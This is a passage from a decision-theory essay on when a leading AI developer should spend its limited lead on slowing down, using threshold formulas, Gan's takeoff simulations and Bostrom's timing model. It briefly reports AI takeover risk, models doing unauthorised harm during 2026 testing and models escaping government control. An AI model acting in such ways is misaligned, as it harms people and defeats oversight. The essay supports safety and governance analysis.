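There may be no sharp point of no return. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose control gradually, over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

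The expected loss from waiting can be the same whether danger grows gradually or arrives at a sharp point of no return whose date is unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sharp point is equally likely to fall in any of the next 24 months. A leader that waits ten months then has a 42 percent chance of having lost all its ability to prevent a catastrophe and a 58 percent chance of having lost none. If that ability instead declines evenly over the same 24 months, the leader has certainly lost 42 percent of it after ten months. In both cases, the leader loses an expected 4 percent or so of its original ability for each month it waits, because uncertainty about the date of the sharp point spreads the expected loss over all the months.

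Whether the loss is gradual or sudden does change what the leader can do next. If it is gradual, a slowdown after ten months can still save the remaining 58 percent, unless the main danger comes from systems already in use, in which case a late pause can even raise the risk. The leader may also notice after three months that an eighth is gone and slow down then. With a sharp point, it sees nothing during those three months and may learn of its mistake only when it is too late. Gradual danger therefore makes some waiting more acceptable, but only if the leader can see the loss as it happens. If Kokotajlo is right that the loss may already have begun without anyone being sure, this advantage is small.

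The number of chances to correct a mistake also depends on reaction time. Suppose the first visible harm appears when AI can do two-day tasks, and irreversible harm becomes possible three doublings later, at sixteen-day tasks. If each doubling takes four months, a leader that needs three months to react has a year, which is enough time to react four times. If each doubling takes one month, that leader can react only once. A leader that could react within a month would have twelve chances in the first case and three in the second.

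A reaction can also fail to correct the problem. In early July, OpenAI's responders found a compromised server, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face began within the week.

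## How likely danger must be before slowing down pays

A leader usually has to decide whether to slow down before it knows whether its current systems are dangerous. It therefore needs a *threshold probability*, the probability of present danger above which slowing down has a lower expected loss than not slowing down.

### The formula

Doctors have a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis. Anticoagulants, for example, prevent blood clots but can cause severe bleeding, so a doctor who gives them to a patient without a clot risks harm with no benefit. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to calculate the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. The same method can be used to calculate how likely danger must be before slowing down is better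 than continuing at the same pace.

Let $C_{early}$ be the extra loss from slowing down when there is no danger, compared with carrying on. Let $C_{late}$ be the extra loss from carrying on when there is danger, compared with slowing down. Suppose $C_{late}$ is 3 units and $C_{early}$ is 1, and 100 leaders each face a 10 percent chance of danger. If they all slow down, the 90 who were safe lose 1 unit each, or 90 in total. If they all carry on, the 10 who were in danger lose 3 units each, or 30 in total, so carrying on is better. At a 40 percent chance of danger, they lose 60 units in total if they all slow down and 120 if they all carry on, so slowing down is better. The totals are equal at 25 percent, where both are 75.

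In general, if $p$ is the probability of present danger, slowing down has the lower expected loss when

$$p \cdot C_{late} > (1-p)\cdot C_{early}.$$

Adding $p \cdot C_{early}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two losses gives

$$p > \frac{C_{early}}{C_{early}+C_{late}}.$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version of the threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $H$.

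$C_{late}$ is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that slowing down would have prevented, minus the losses the slowdown would have caused. After the point of no return, slowing down can't prevent any harm, so no probability of danger justifies it, however severe the catastrophe.

A leader that follows the formula will also have many false alarms. If the threshold is a 25 percent chance of danger, a leader that slows down just above it will find no danger about three times in four. In 2023 prominent people signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper on regulating dangerous and irreversible technologies, judges in hindsight that the call was premature, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The paper dates from June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But we can't tell from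 the harmless years that followed the letter whether a pause would have been a mistake, because that depends on how likely danger seemed in 2023 and how much would have been lost by pausing.

### One margin and two dangers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader can spend its margin only once. If danger is present and the leader carries on, the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. Spending the margin cuts it to 20 percent, a reduction of 30 percentage points. If there is no danger now, there is a chance $q$ that it comes later, and the margin would then reduce the risk by the same 30 points. A leader that has already spent its margin on a false alarm has lost that protection, so the mistake costs it $q$ times 30 points on average. The threshold is therefore

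$$\frac{30q}{30q+30}=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If the chance of later danger is 20 percent, slowing down is worthwhile when present danger is more than 17 percent likely. If later danger is certain, the threshold is 50 percent.

The leader should spend the margin now if danger is more likely to be present today than to come later. When $q = 1$, danger is certain to come at one time or the other, so the leader should spend the margin at the more likely time. When $q = 0.2$ and present danger is 17 percent likely, the chance of later danger is a fifth of the remaining 83 percent, which is also 17 percent.

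The 30 points cancel out, and so does the severity of the catastrophe, because the later danger would be just as bad. The threshold depends on whether the leader will need the margin again. Oddly, this means that people who are very worried about future AI need stronger evidence of present danger before they spend a margin that they can't replace. The AI Futures Project's example gives a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover at full speed. Someone who would still accept that figure after learning that today's systems are harmless has a $q$ of at least 0.75 and a threshold of at least 43 percent.

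If one danger is more severe than the other, severity matters again, but it may weigh against slowing down now. Suppose the worst disaster today's systems could cause is a tenth as bad as the worst that later systems could cause. With a 20 percent chance of later danger, the threshold for slowing down now rises from 17 to 67 percent.

Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Suppose this delay is as bad as 3 points of catastrophe risk, and ignore the cost of any later delay. A false alarm then costs $6 + 3 = 9$ points. If danger is present, slowing down gains only $30 - 3 = 27$ points, so the threshold rises from 17 percent to

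$$\frac{9}{9+27}=25\%.$$

(If a later slowdown also cost 3 points, the threshold would be about 24 percent.)

Three points is a lot for a delay of several months. About 0.8 percent of people die each year. Even if a year's slowdown meant that AI came too late to save any of them, the loss would be about 0.8 percent of that from a catastrophe that kills everyone, or 0.8 points. At 0.8 points the threshold is 19 percent, and lower still for people who give weight to future generations. Lost revenue and services add to the harm, but they would have to matter a great deal to bring the total to 3 points.

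The threshold changes as follows with the chance of later danger and the cost of delay:

| Chance of later danger | No delay cost | 3 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% | 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% | 40% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 55% | 67% |

The chance of later danger has a large effect in every column. How much the margin reduces the risk matters only if delay has a cost. If the margin prevented 10 points of risk at either time instead of 30, the threshold would stay at 17 percent without a delay cost but rise from 25 to 42 percent with a delay cost of 3 points. When delay has a cost, a leader that expects little from a slowdown therefore needs to be much surer of the danger.

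People also weigh the same losses differently. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this with a factor for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. In the example, someone who minds delay twice as much has a threshold of 33 percent instead of 25 percent.

All these thresholds refer to the probability that danger is present, which is higher than the probability of catastrophe. In the example, a present danger leads to catastrophe half the time if the leader carries on, so a 25 percent chance of danger means a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from today's systems at 15 percent should therefore slow down, even though 15 is less than 25. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood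 clot, and then use the ordinary threshold, they count that event twice and may treat too few patients.

### Is any suspicion enough?

Many people will find these thresholds far too high. They argue that a catastrophe would be so much worse than a few lost months that any real suspicion of danger justifies slowing down. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports one version of this view, that exposing the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible.

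Bostrom answers the argument for slowing down by pointing to the people who die while they wait for superintelligence. That won't persuade someone who cares mainly about future generations. But the argument has another problem even if delay does no harm, because slowing down now could use up the months that would have prevented the same catastrophe later.

If the catastrophe in the example were ten times as bad relative to the delay, the threshold would fall from 25 to 17.5 percent. If it were a hundred times as bad, the threshold would be slightly above 16.7 percent, and it would not fall below that figure however severe the catastrophe. Greater severity can make the harm from delay negligible by comparison, but it increases the loss from wasting the margin in the same proportion as the loss from ignoring a real danger.

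The argument does work if the leader can renew its margin before the next danger or expects no later danger. Then the only harm from slowing down is the delay itself, and the threshold is a 10 percent probability of danger. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent, and any serious suspicion is enough to justify slowing down. The argument also works for precautions that use up no margin, such as moving computing power from customers to safety research. A company can reasonably do this at a much lower probability of danger than would justify pausing capability work.

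In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argues for saving pauses until later. He expects a later pause to have much more impact and, because there would be clear evidence of what AI can do, more political support. He fears that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up the chance of a later one. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar plan called the Surgical Pause, in which the West would pause for just under two years if it were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind. The essay notes that people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. The plan's supporters suggest being very conservative about both. But slowing down early to guard against the present danger leaves less margin for the later one.

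One good reply in favour of slowing down now is that the leader may have better tools by the time the later danger comes, and so may need the spent margin less. If this halves the value of the later margin from 30 points to 15, the threshold without a delay cost falls from 17 to 9 percent. But the same tools could also make a month of later slowdown more productive. If they raise the value of the later margin from 30 points to 45, the threshold rises to 23 percent. So this reply depends on whether the tools replace the extra months or make them more productive.

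Slowing down may also win allies or lead to an agreement between rivals. If it has a one-in-four chance of producing an agreement that restores the margin, the threshold falls from 17 to 13 percent. A first slowdown could also leave inspectors, legal powers and practical experience that make the next one easier. Shulman worries about the opposite effect, and we have little evidence about which is larger.

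The formula $q/(1+q)$ already favours spending the margin on the present danger, because it leaves out any later danger that follows a real present one. A saved margin is useless if catastrophe strikes first, but that does not make spending it early the better choice when both dangers are certain to come. A leader that spends its margin on the first danger survives it with a probability of 80 percent and the second with 50 percent, so it survives both with a probability of 40 percent. Saving the margin for the second danger swaps the two probabilities and again gives 40 percent. If the later danger has the same chance $q$ of coming whether or not the present one is real, the threshold rises from $q/(1+q)$ to $q$. That is 20 percent instead of 17 in the main example, and 100 percent instead of 50 if later danger is certain.

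The need to survive is therefore not by itself a reason to spend the margin early. But a leader that survives the present danger gains time, and may find allies, better tools or a new margin before the next one.

### When people disagree about the probability

A leader's advisers may give very different probabilities of danger. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that come from different assumptions. Manski thinks researchers should report the range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow, even if the public would prefer a single number.

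Some disagreements make no difference. If the threshold is 25 percent, an adviser who puts the chance of danger at 30 percent and one who puts it at 90 should both recommend slowing down. But suppose one adviser says 5 percent and the other 35. In the example with a 20 percent chance of later danger and a delay cost of 3 points, the possible losses are:

- 23 points if danger is present and the leader slows down (20 points of risk plus 3 for the delay);
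- 50 points if danger is present and it carries on;
- 13 points if there is no danger now and it slows down (a 20 percent chance of later facing a 50 percent risk, plus 3 for the delay);
- 4 points if there is no danger now and it keeps its margin.

Weighting these losses by each adviser's probability gives the expected losses below. An action's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best available action.

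| | Danger is 5% likely | Danger is 35% likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 13.5 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| Keep the margin | 6.3 | 20.1 | 3.6 |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes several rules for such cases. A leader that minimises expected loss has to decide how much to trust each adviser. If it trusts them equally, it uses the average of their estimates, 20 percent, and keeps its margin. Under a worst-case rule, the leader doesn't need to weigh the advisers. It compares the largest possible loss from slowing down, 16.5, with the largest from keeping its margin, 20.1, and slows down. Under minimax regret, it compares the largest regrets from the same two choices, 7.2 and 3.6, and keeps its margin.

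Each rule uses a different probability. In this example, the worst-case rule is always equivalent to believing the most worried adviser, because danger increases the loss from both actions. Minimax regret is equivalent to comparing the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates with the threshold. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar midpoint result for a choice between a known status quo and a policy whose value is uncertain. In that setting, the worst-case rule keeps the status quo whatever the evidence.

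Minimax regret seems the more reasonable of the two because it accounts for both mistakes. But it gives a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme view. If a third adviser says 60 percent, the midpoint rises from 20 to 32.5 percent and the leader should slow down, even if fifty more advisers say 10 percent. So the leader still has to decide which advisers are credible enough to include.

The leader could also spend part of its margin now and save the rest. If every month is equally useful, spending a third now reduces the largest possible regret to 2.4 points, which is lower than if it spent all or none of the margin now. A leader that minimises expected loss gains nothing from splitting the margin unless the first months are worth more than the later ones.

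So far the advisers have agreed on the chance of later danger. If they can't agree on that either, the leader can treat present danger, later danger and no danger at all as separate cases:

| | Danger now | Danger later | No danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 23 | 53 | 3 |
| Keep the margin | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The worst-case rule now favours keeping the margin, because the largest losses are 53 points for slowing down and 50 for keeping it. Minimax regret gives the same result, with largest regrets of 33 and 27. Without the 3 points lost to delay, both rules would give a tie. With one margin and two equally bad dangers, the worst case looks almost the same either way, so it is a weak reason to slow down, though people often cite it as one.

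*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose between climate policies when climate and economic models disagree, which leads to faster emissions cuts. This conclusion may not apply to AI. A country that cuts emissions this year can generally cut them again next year, but an AI leader that has used up its margin cannot slow down again without losing its lead.

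Advisers may also disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Gan takes a worst-case approach, asking when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year, even if safety research is as unproductive as the evidence allows. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety work. Bringing the risk down to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power in safety research, if that research is as productive as he assumes. The company has 30 months, which includes 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

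Protecting against the worst case, where possible, means customers give up a lot of value. One of Gan's plans works when safety research productivity is within 21 percent of the lowest level at which any plan could succeed. Under that plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. They lose only 4.1 percent under the plan that begins with 7.5 months of safety work, but that plan relies on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes.

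## At which stage a month of safety work removes the most risk

The margin probably removes more risk at some stages of development than at others, although the thresholds above assume that it always removes the same amount. Later in development, researchers have stronger systems to study and can use them as assistants. But by then the leader has already taken part of the risk, and the system it keeps running during the delay is more dangerous.

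### Waiting for a single launch

Binder's 2021 model contains only one decision, when to launch a superintelligent system. A safe system protects humanity for good and an unsafe one destroys it. Before the launch, something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* restates the model's result in a footnote. Humanity should wait as long as safety improves faster, in proportional terms, than the background danger accumulates, and launch when the two rates are equal.

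Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well, and that another month of research would raise this to 80.8 percent, a proportional gain of 1 percent. If the background danger is 0.2 percent a month, waiting is better, because the chance of surviving the month and then launching safely is 0.998 × 80.8, or 80.6 percent. Once a launch has a 98 percent chance of going well and another month adds only 0.1 points, launching immediately is better, because waiting would lower the overall chance to 97.9 percent.

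A developer can use this condition to decide when to stop waiting and launch a single model. But companies train a long series of models, and any of them might be dangerous. A leading company with a few months to spend also needs to know where in the series to spend them.

### What one month is worth

Gan makes the same kind of comparison at every point in the series. If the company pauses for a month and then continues as it would have done anyway, the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

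$$v = mA - w.$$

Here $m$ is the safety knowledge gained during the month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the hazard of pausing, which comes from the model already in use. Knowledge is measured so that a gain of $m$ multiplies every later hazard by $e^{-m}$. A small gain therefore removes roughly a fraction $m$ of the hazard ahead.

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The takeoff runs from AI that automates coding (month 0) to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything (month 18). Both figures are judgments, not estimates. Gan's study is a working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output himself.

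At month 0, $m$ is 0.086, $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is 0.002, so the first month is worth

$$0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002 = 0.117.$$

One month of safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Twelve such months would lower it to 40 percent, the figure Gan used to fit $m$.

His formulas give the following values for a month's pause at later dates:

| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead | Removed by the research | Added by standing still | Net reduction |
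|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month of safety work falls because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and because the model in use becomes more dangerous. From month 15.9 onwards, a month's pause adds more hazard than a month of research removes, so pausing makes catastrophe more likely.

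Most of the change comes late because AI improves slowly for about a year in this scenario and then very fast. The last three months cover the upper half of the capability range and about three quarters of the danger. A leader that waits until month 12 loses only a quarter of the value of a month's pause, but one that waits until month 15 loses two thirds. A late pause is hard to time because nobody will know in advance that the takeoff lasts 18 months, and a leader that aims for the last good moment could easily miss it by a few weeks.

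The date when pausing stops helping also depends on how the company uses its computing power. If it moves compute from capability research to safety, the first month is worth 0.255 and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, pausing helps only until month 14.8.

The negative values depend on the dangerous model staying in use, in which case a month's pause at month 17 adds 0.126 to the cumulative hazard. If the company could remove this danger completely by switching the model off, the same pause would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.057, half the value of the first month.

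Gan also assumes that the danger ends at month 18, perhaps because a top-expert AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If a quarter of the danger came after that date, more of it would remain for late research to reduce, but by the same formulas the latest useful start would move only from month 15.9 to about month 16.4.

### The case for pausing late

The AI Futures Project thinks that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. This is one of its objections to fixed limits on research compute, which provide most of their extra time while systems are still fairly weak.

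The disagreement with Gan is narrower than it sounds, because the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should start at roughly his month 0, when AI fully automates coding. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think slowing down aggressively today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good. A calculation that supports slowing down at month 0 therefore doesn't by itself support pausing now.

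The group's reasons for starting before the ideal moment include the precedent and experience that an early slowdown would provide. Waiting is also risky in practice, because a government that plans to wait for automated coding may change its mind before then, or people may not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a stronger case for waiting. Bostrom adds a model with several phases to the basic delay model discussed earlier. Before superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, try out safeguards on it and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce weeks to months of very fast safety progress, followed by about a year of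 fairly fast progress, several years at roughly the rate before the system existed, and then very slow progress.

For a wide range of starting risks, the best plan in this model is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In several scenarios, it is also worth speeding up before the pause, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The productive phase then starts sooner, and fewer people die waiting.

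A simple example shows how much a burst could matter. Suppose that a month of research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk before the system exists, 20 percent in each of the first three months afterwards, and 5 percent a month after that. (The numbers are invented.) A leader with six months to spend has these options:

- six months early leave 89 percent of the original risk;
- three months early and three late leave 48 percent;
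- six months late leave 44 percent.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first three months after the system exists. The leader should save three months of its margin for that period, but the timing of the other months matters much less.

Nobody has measured such a burst, and the lengths of the phases are assumptions. The model also assumes that AI catastrophe happens only at launch. While the finished system waits, people die of ordinary causes, but the system does not escape or cause a disaster. Bostrom does consider that the world may become more dangerous at this stage, but doubling the death rate to one in 20 a year shortens the best pauses only moderately. In Gan's scenario, the hazard of standing still at month 17 is more than 40 times that rate. The two models therefore differ on how fast research goes and on whether a company can safely keep a very powerful system out of use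 while studying it.

### What decides between early and late

Gan tests two reasons for pausing later. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and what developers learn from early systems may become somewhat less useful when they move on to stronger ones. In each case, the company pauses for twelve months, moves its compute from capability research to safety research, and then resumes development at the original pace.

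| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Risk left if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk left at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

Either change alone has little effect on the best date, but together they move it by nine months. A tripling of productivity makes no difference in the second row, partly because productivity rises with capability, which rises slowly at first. At month 9.2, research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start.

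The other reason is that a year's pause at the start already removes 89 percent of all later hazard if the knowledge lasts. Pausing at month 9.2 would raise this to about 93 percent, but by then the company would have developed for nine months without the extra protection, and the hazard during a pause would have more than tripled. But if half of the knowledge fades, the early pause leaves a third of the final system's hazard, and the later pause reduces this to about a fifth. This larger gain makes up for the late start.

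The best stage for a month of safety work depends on how much early knowledge still applies to later models. Differences in productivity between stages matter mainly if little of it does. Even when both assumptions favour waiting, choosing the best date lowers the risk by only 3 points, while the loss of early knowledge adds about 15. A method that still works on the next generation of models would therefore reduce risk much more than a well-timed pause.

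A tripling spread over the whole takeoff is much gentler than the burst Bostrom expects. But in Gan's basic scenario, no burst would be large enough to justify waiting until month 15, because by then the company has already run a 29 percent risk of catastrophe. Even if a pause at that point removed all later risk, the total risk would still be nearly twice the 15 percent left by a year's pause at the start. To match that 15 percent, even a pause that removed all later risk would have to begin by about month 12.

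If Bostrom is right that nearly all the danger comes with the launch, the company has run almost no risk by month 15, and the late pause is clearly better. The best time to pause therefore depends at least as much on how much can go wrong before the most capable system exists as on how fast research on that system would go. The break-ins of 2026 show that models can do unauthorised harm while companies are still training and testing them, although none of that harm was close to catastrophic.

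The length of the takeoff matters too. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the best start stays at month 0 if all knowledge lasts. If half of the knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 21.3, or to month 26.1 if productivity also triples. In that last case, waiting for the best date gains about 6 points instead of 3. A takeoff of 36 months is well within the range of current forecasts. The AI Futures Model forecasts he cites have medians between 9 and 18 months, but they leave a 10 percent chance of a takeoff longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

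The 75 percent risk figure does not affect the best dates, because a lower figure reduces every hazard in the same proportion, but it does affect how much risk a pause removes. Gan mentions lower estimates, such as medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. At 5 percent, the first month would remove about 0.4 percentage points of risk instead of 3.

### Rules that slow down early or late

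The dispute also affects which rule a government should choose. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research slow development from the start. A limit on monthly risk, which the AI Futures Project prefers if assessors can apply it well, takes effect mostly near the end, when risk is high. Gan sets both rules to use up a year of margin and compares them under different assumptions. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe relative to full speed, in percentage points.

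| Assumption about safety research | Minimum compute shares | Limit on monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scenario | −58.6 | −10.5 |
| Half as productive | −34.7 | +20.8 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | −47.2 | +1.9 |
| Productivity triples with capability | −63.2 | −65.0 |
| Productivity grows with compute | −70.9 | −73.7 |

Slowing late is slightly better if research becomes much more productive, and far worse if it doesn't. If research is weak, the company has to slow down for longer to stay under the limit, and it spends that time running dangerous models. Minimum compute shares lower the risk in all ten versions that Gan tries. They would raise the risk by 5.4 points if safety research achieved nothing, but a government that doesn't know how productive late research will be has good reason to prefer them.

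The comparison may understate how well the risk limit would work. In the simulation, a company that reaches the limit can only slow down and move the freed compute to safety research. The AI Futures Project hopes that a real company would also respond by choosing safer designs, watching its models more closely or withdrawing a misaligned one. Any of these could lower the risk with less delay.

### Keeping monthly risk under a ceiling

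Gan gives a test for whether a single pause can keep both of a regulator's promises, a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay no longer than the margin:

1. The hazard must not have exceeded the ceiling before the pause begins.
2. The model in use must stay below the ceiling during the pause.
3. The pause must be long enough to keep the hazard below the ceiling after development resumes, but no longer than the margin.

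He applies the test to the case most favourable to waiting, in which productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades. The margin and the pause are both twelve months.

| Ceiling on the hazard per month | Pause needed if it starts at month 0 | Starts that pass | Best start that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | None | None |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 |
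| 0.30 | 16.0 months | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 |

With a ceiling of 0.15, the company has little more than two months in which it can usefully start a pause. If it pauses before month 13.5, research is not yet productive enough and too much of the knowledge fades, so a year of work can't protect the final models. If it pauses after month 15.8, it has already broken the ceiling, and later safety work can't undo that.

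A hazard of 0.15 means a roughly 14 percent chance of catastrophe every month, so staying under this ceiling does not ensure safety. No start passes the test at the lowest ceiling in the table, 0.0492, which is the one in Gan's main scenario. That ceiling allows each of three companies a risk of about 1.6 percent a month, close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

The monthly ceiling can rule out a safer choice. The best start that passes at 0.15 leaves a total risk of 31.8 percent, while pausing at month 0 fails the test but leaves 30.2 percent, because it protects more of the development that follows. The ceiling also does little to limit total risk. If a company spent 30 months at a monthly hazard of exactly 0.0492, the probability of catastrophe over that period would be 77 percent. A limit on cumulative hazard would be closer to what a regulator wants, though it would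 have the same problem with the deadline.

### When no rule can keep both promises

In this test, safety research returns to its usual share of compute once a pause ends. A company can do better by keeping most of its spare compute in safety research. But as described earlier, no plan can keep both promises in Gan's scenario if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes.

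This limit exists because cutting the final model's hazard 57-fold, down to the ceiling, takes $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$ units of knowledge. Even if a company puts all of its compute into safety research, it learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual, because extra compute has diminishing returns. At that rate, 0.236 units a month, the work takes the 17.2 months given earlier. If research is half as productive, it takes at least 34.4 months, which is more than the 30 available. Changing the schedule does not help, because the total is the same whether the company does the work early, late or in several stages. The regulator would have to accept a higher ceiling or a longer delay, unless someone finds a better research method or makes the final model less dangerous to begin with.

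The real requirement is higher than 0.57, because this calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model. At 0.69, Gan can give a plan that works, in which the company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models at the original pace, putting all remaining compute into safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69, he can neither find a plan nor rule one out.

The limit of 0.57 does not depend on the 75 percent risk of catastrophe, as long as the ceiling changes in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the ceiling would be 0.0037 a month and the limit would still be 0.57. A 36-month takeoff lowers the limit to 0.50 because the company has more time to learn. A regulator cannot tell today whether actual research is above or below the limit.

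### Compute that builds up during a pause

The company may move faster after a pause than before it, though we have assumed so far that it resumes at its old pace. If its compute doubles every six months and it keeps buying chips during a one-year pause, it will have four times as much compute at the end. Under Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute, it would resume at twice its old speed.

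A twelve-month pause at month 0 would then delay the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months, so it would not give society an extra year to prepare for the most capable systems. The leader would still use up twelve months of margin, because its first new model after the pause would arrive a year late and a rival could overtake it at that point.

The faster progress can make the pause safer because the company spends less time at the later stages, where its models are most dangerous to run. To isolate this effect, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A one-year pause at month 0 then adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the early model is still running, and removes 0.201 later. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

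The amount of risk a pause removes hardly depends on when it begins, but the danger of waiting grows quickly. If the research is useless, a year-long pause that starts after month 12.8 does more harm than good, and one that starts at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

Even an early pause could be harmful if fast development is dangerous in itself. In Gan's model, the step hazard of an advance is the same at any speed, because doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard from training but halves the time the advance takes. If doubling the speed tripled the monthly hazard instead, the same advance would be one and a half times as risky. This seems quite possible, since engineers and regulators can't work twice as fast just because the company has more chips, and a jump in ability gives them less warning.

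*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists this build-up among the ways a pause can backfire. Algorithms may also improve while nobody trains large models, and people lose the chance to get used to weaker systems before much stronger ones arrive. If a pause lasts long enough, dangerous models might run on ordinary consumer hardware, and governments could no longer control them.

The company can avoid the sudden jump by using the extra compute for safety research, which makes the stored-up compute an advantage. In Gan's scenario, developing at the original pace takes half of the company's compute before a year's pause and only an eighth after it. But if rivals caught up during the pause, the company would be under a lot of pressure to use the extra compute for capability research instead.

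The build-up of unused compute is a smaller problem for a country that slows down alone, because its margin runs out after about a year. International agreements could last for years or decades, and the AI Futures Project warns that if an agreement collapsed, the unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for that case.

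## What waiting can teach and when it is worth the risk

A leader close to the threshold may not have to decide immediately. If a test will show in two months whether its systems are dangerous, it can wait for the result and then choose. But if the systems are dangerous, waiting those two months adds to the risk.

### Evidence that could change the decision

The *value of information* is how much the expected loss falls when a decision can wait for a piece of evidence. Evidence that could not change the decision has no value. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to calculate this value. In its example, a company bidding for a contract does not know its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs, because it would change the company's bid much more.

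In the earlier example, with a single margin and no loss from delay, missing a danger adds 30 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and a false alarm adds 6. Suppose danger is 15 percent likely. If the leader slows down, its expected loss is 0.85 × 6, or 5.1 points. If it carries on, its expected loss is 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 points. It should therefore carry on, but the difference is small, because slowing down becomes the better choice once danger is more than 16.7 percent likely.

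Now suppose a test catches danger 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 20 percent of the time. If the leader slows down after an alarm and carries on otherwise, its expected loss is

$$0.15\cdot 0.2\cdot 30 + 0.85\cdot 0.2\cdot 6 = 0.90+1.02 = 1.92.$$

The test is worth about 2.6 points, the difference between 4.5 and 1.9. An alarm raises the probability of danger to 41 percent, well above the threshold, and a pass lowers it to 4 percent.

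The same test would be worthless to someone who initially put the probability of danger below about 5 percent, because even an alarm would leave them below the threshold for slowing down. It would also be worthless to someone who started above 44 percent, who should slow down even after a pass. So an adviser who thinks danger is 2 percent likely and one who thinks it is 60 percent likely can agree that waiting for the result is pointless.

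### How long to wait

If danger is present, suppose each month of waiting adds 5 points of risk. Danger is 15 percent likely, so a month costs 0.75 points on average, and the leader can afford to wait

$$\frac{2.58}{0.75}\approx 3.4\text{ months}.$$

This calculation adds the monthly risk to the 30 points. If each month instead uses up 5 of the 30 points that a slowdown could have saved, the limit is about 4.3 months. An alarm after that comes too late, because slowing down would prevent too little for a 41 percent chance of danger to justify it.

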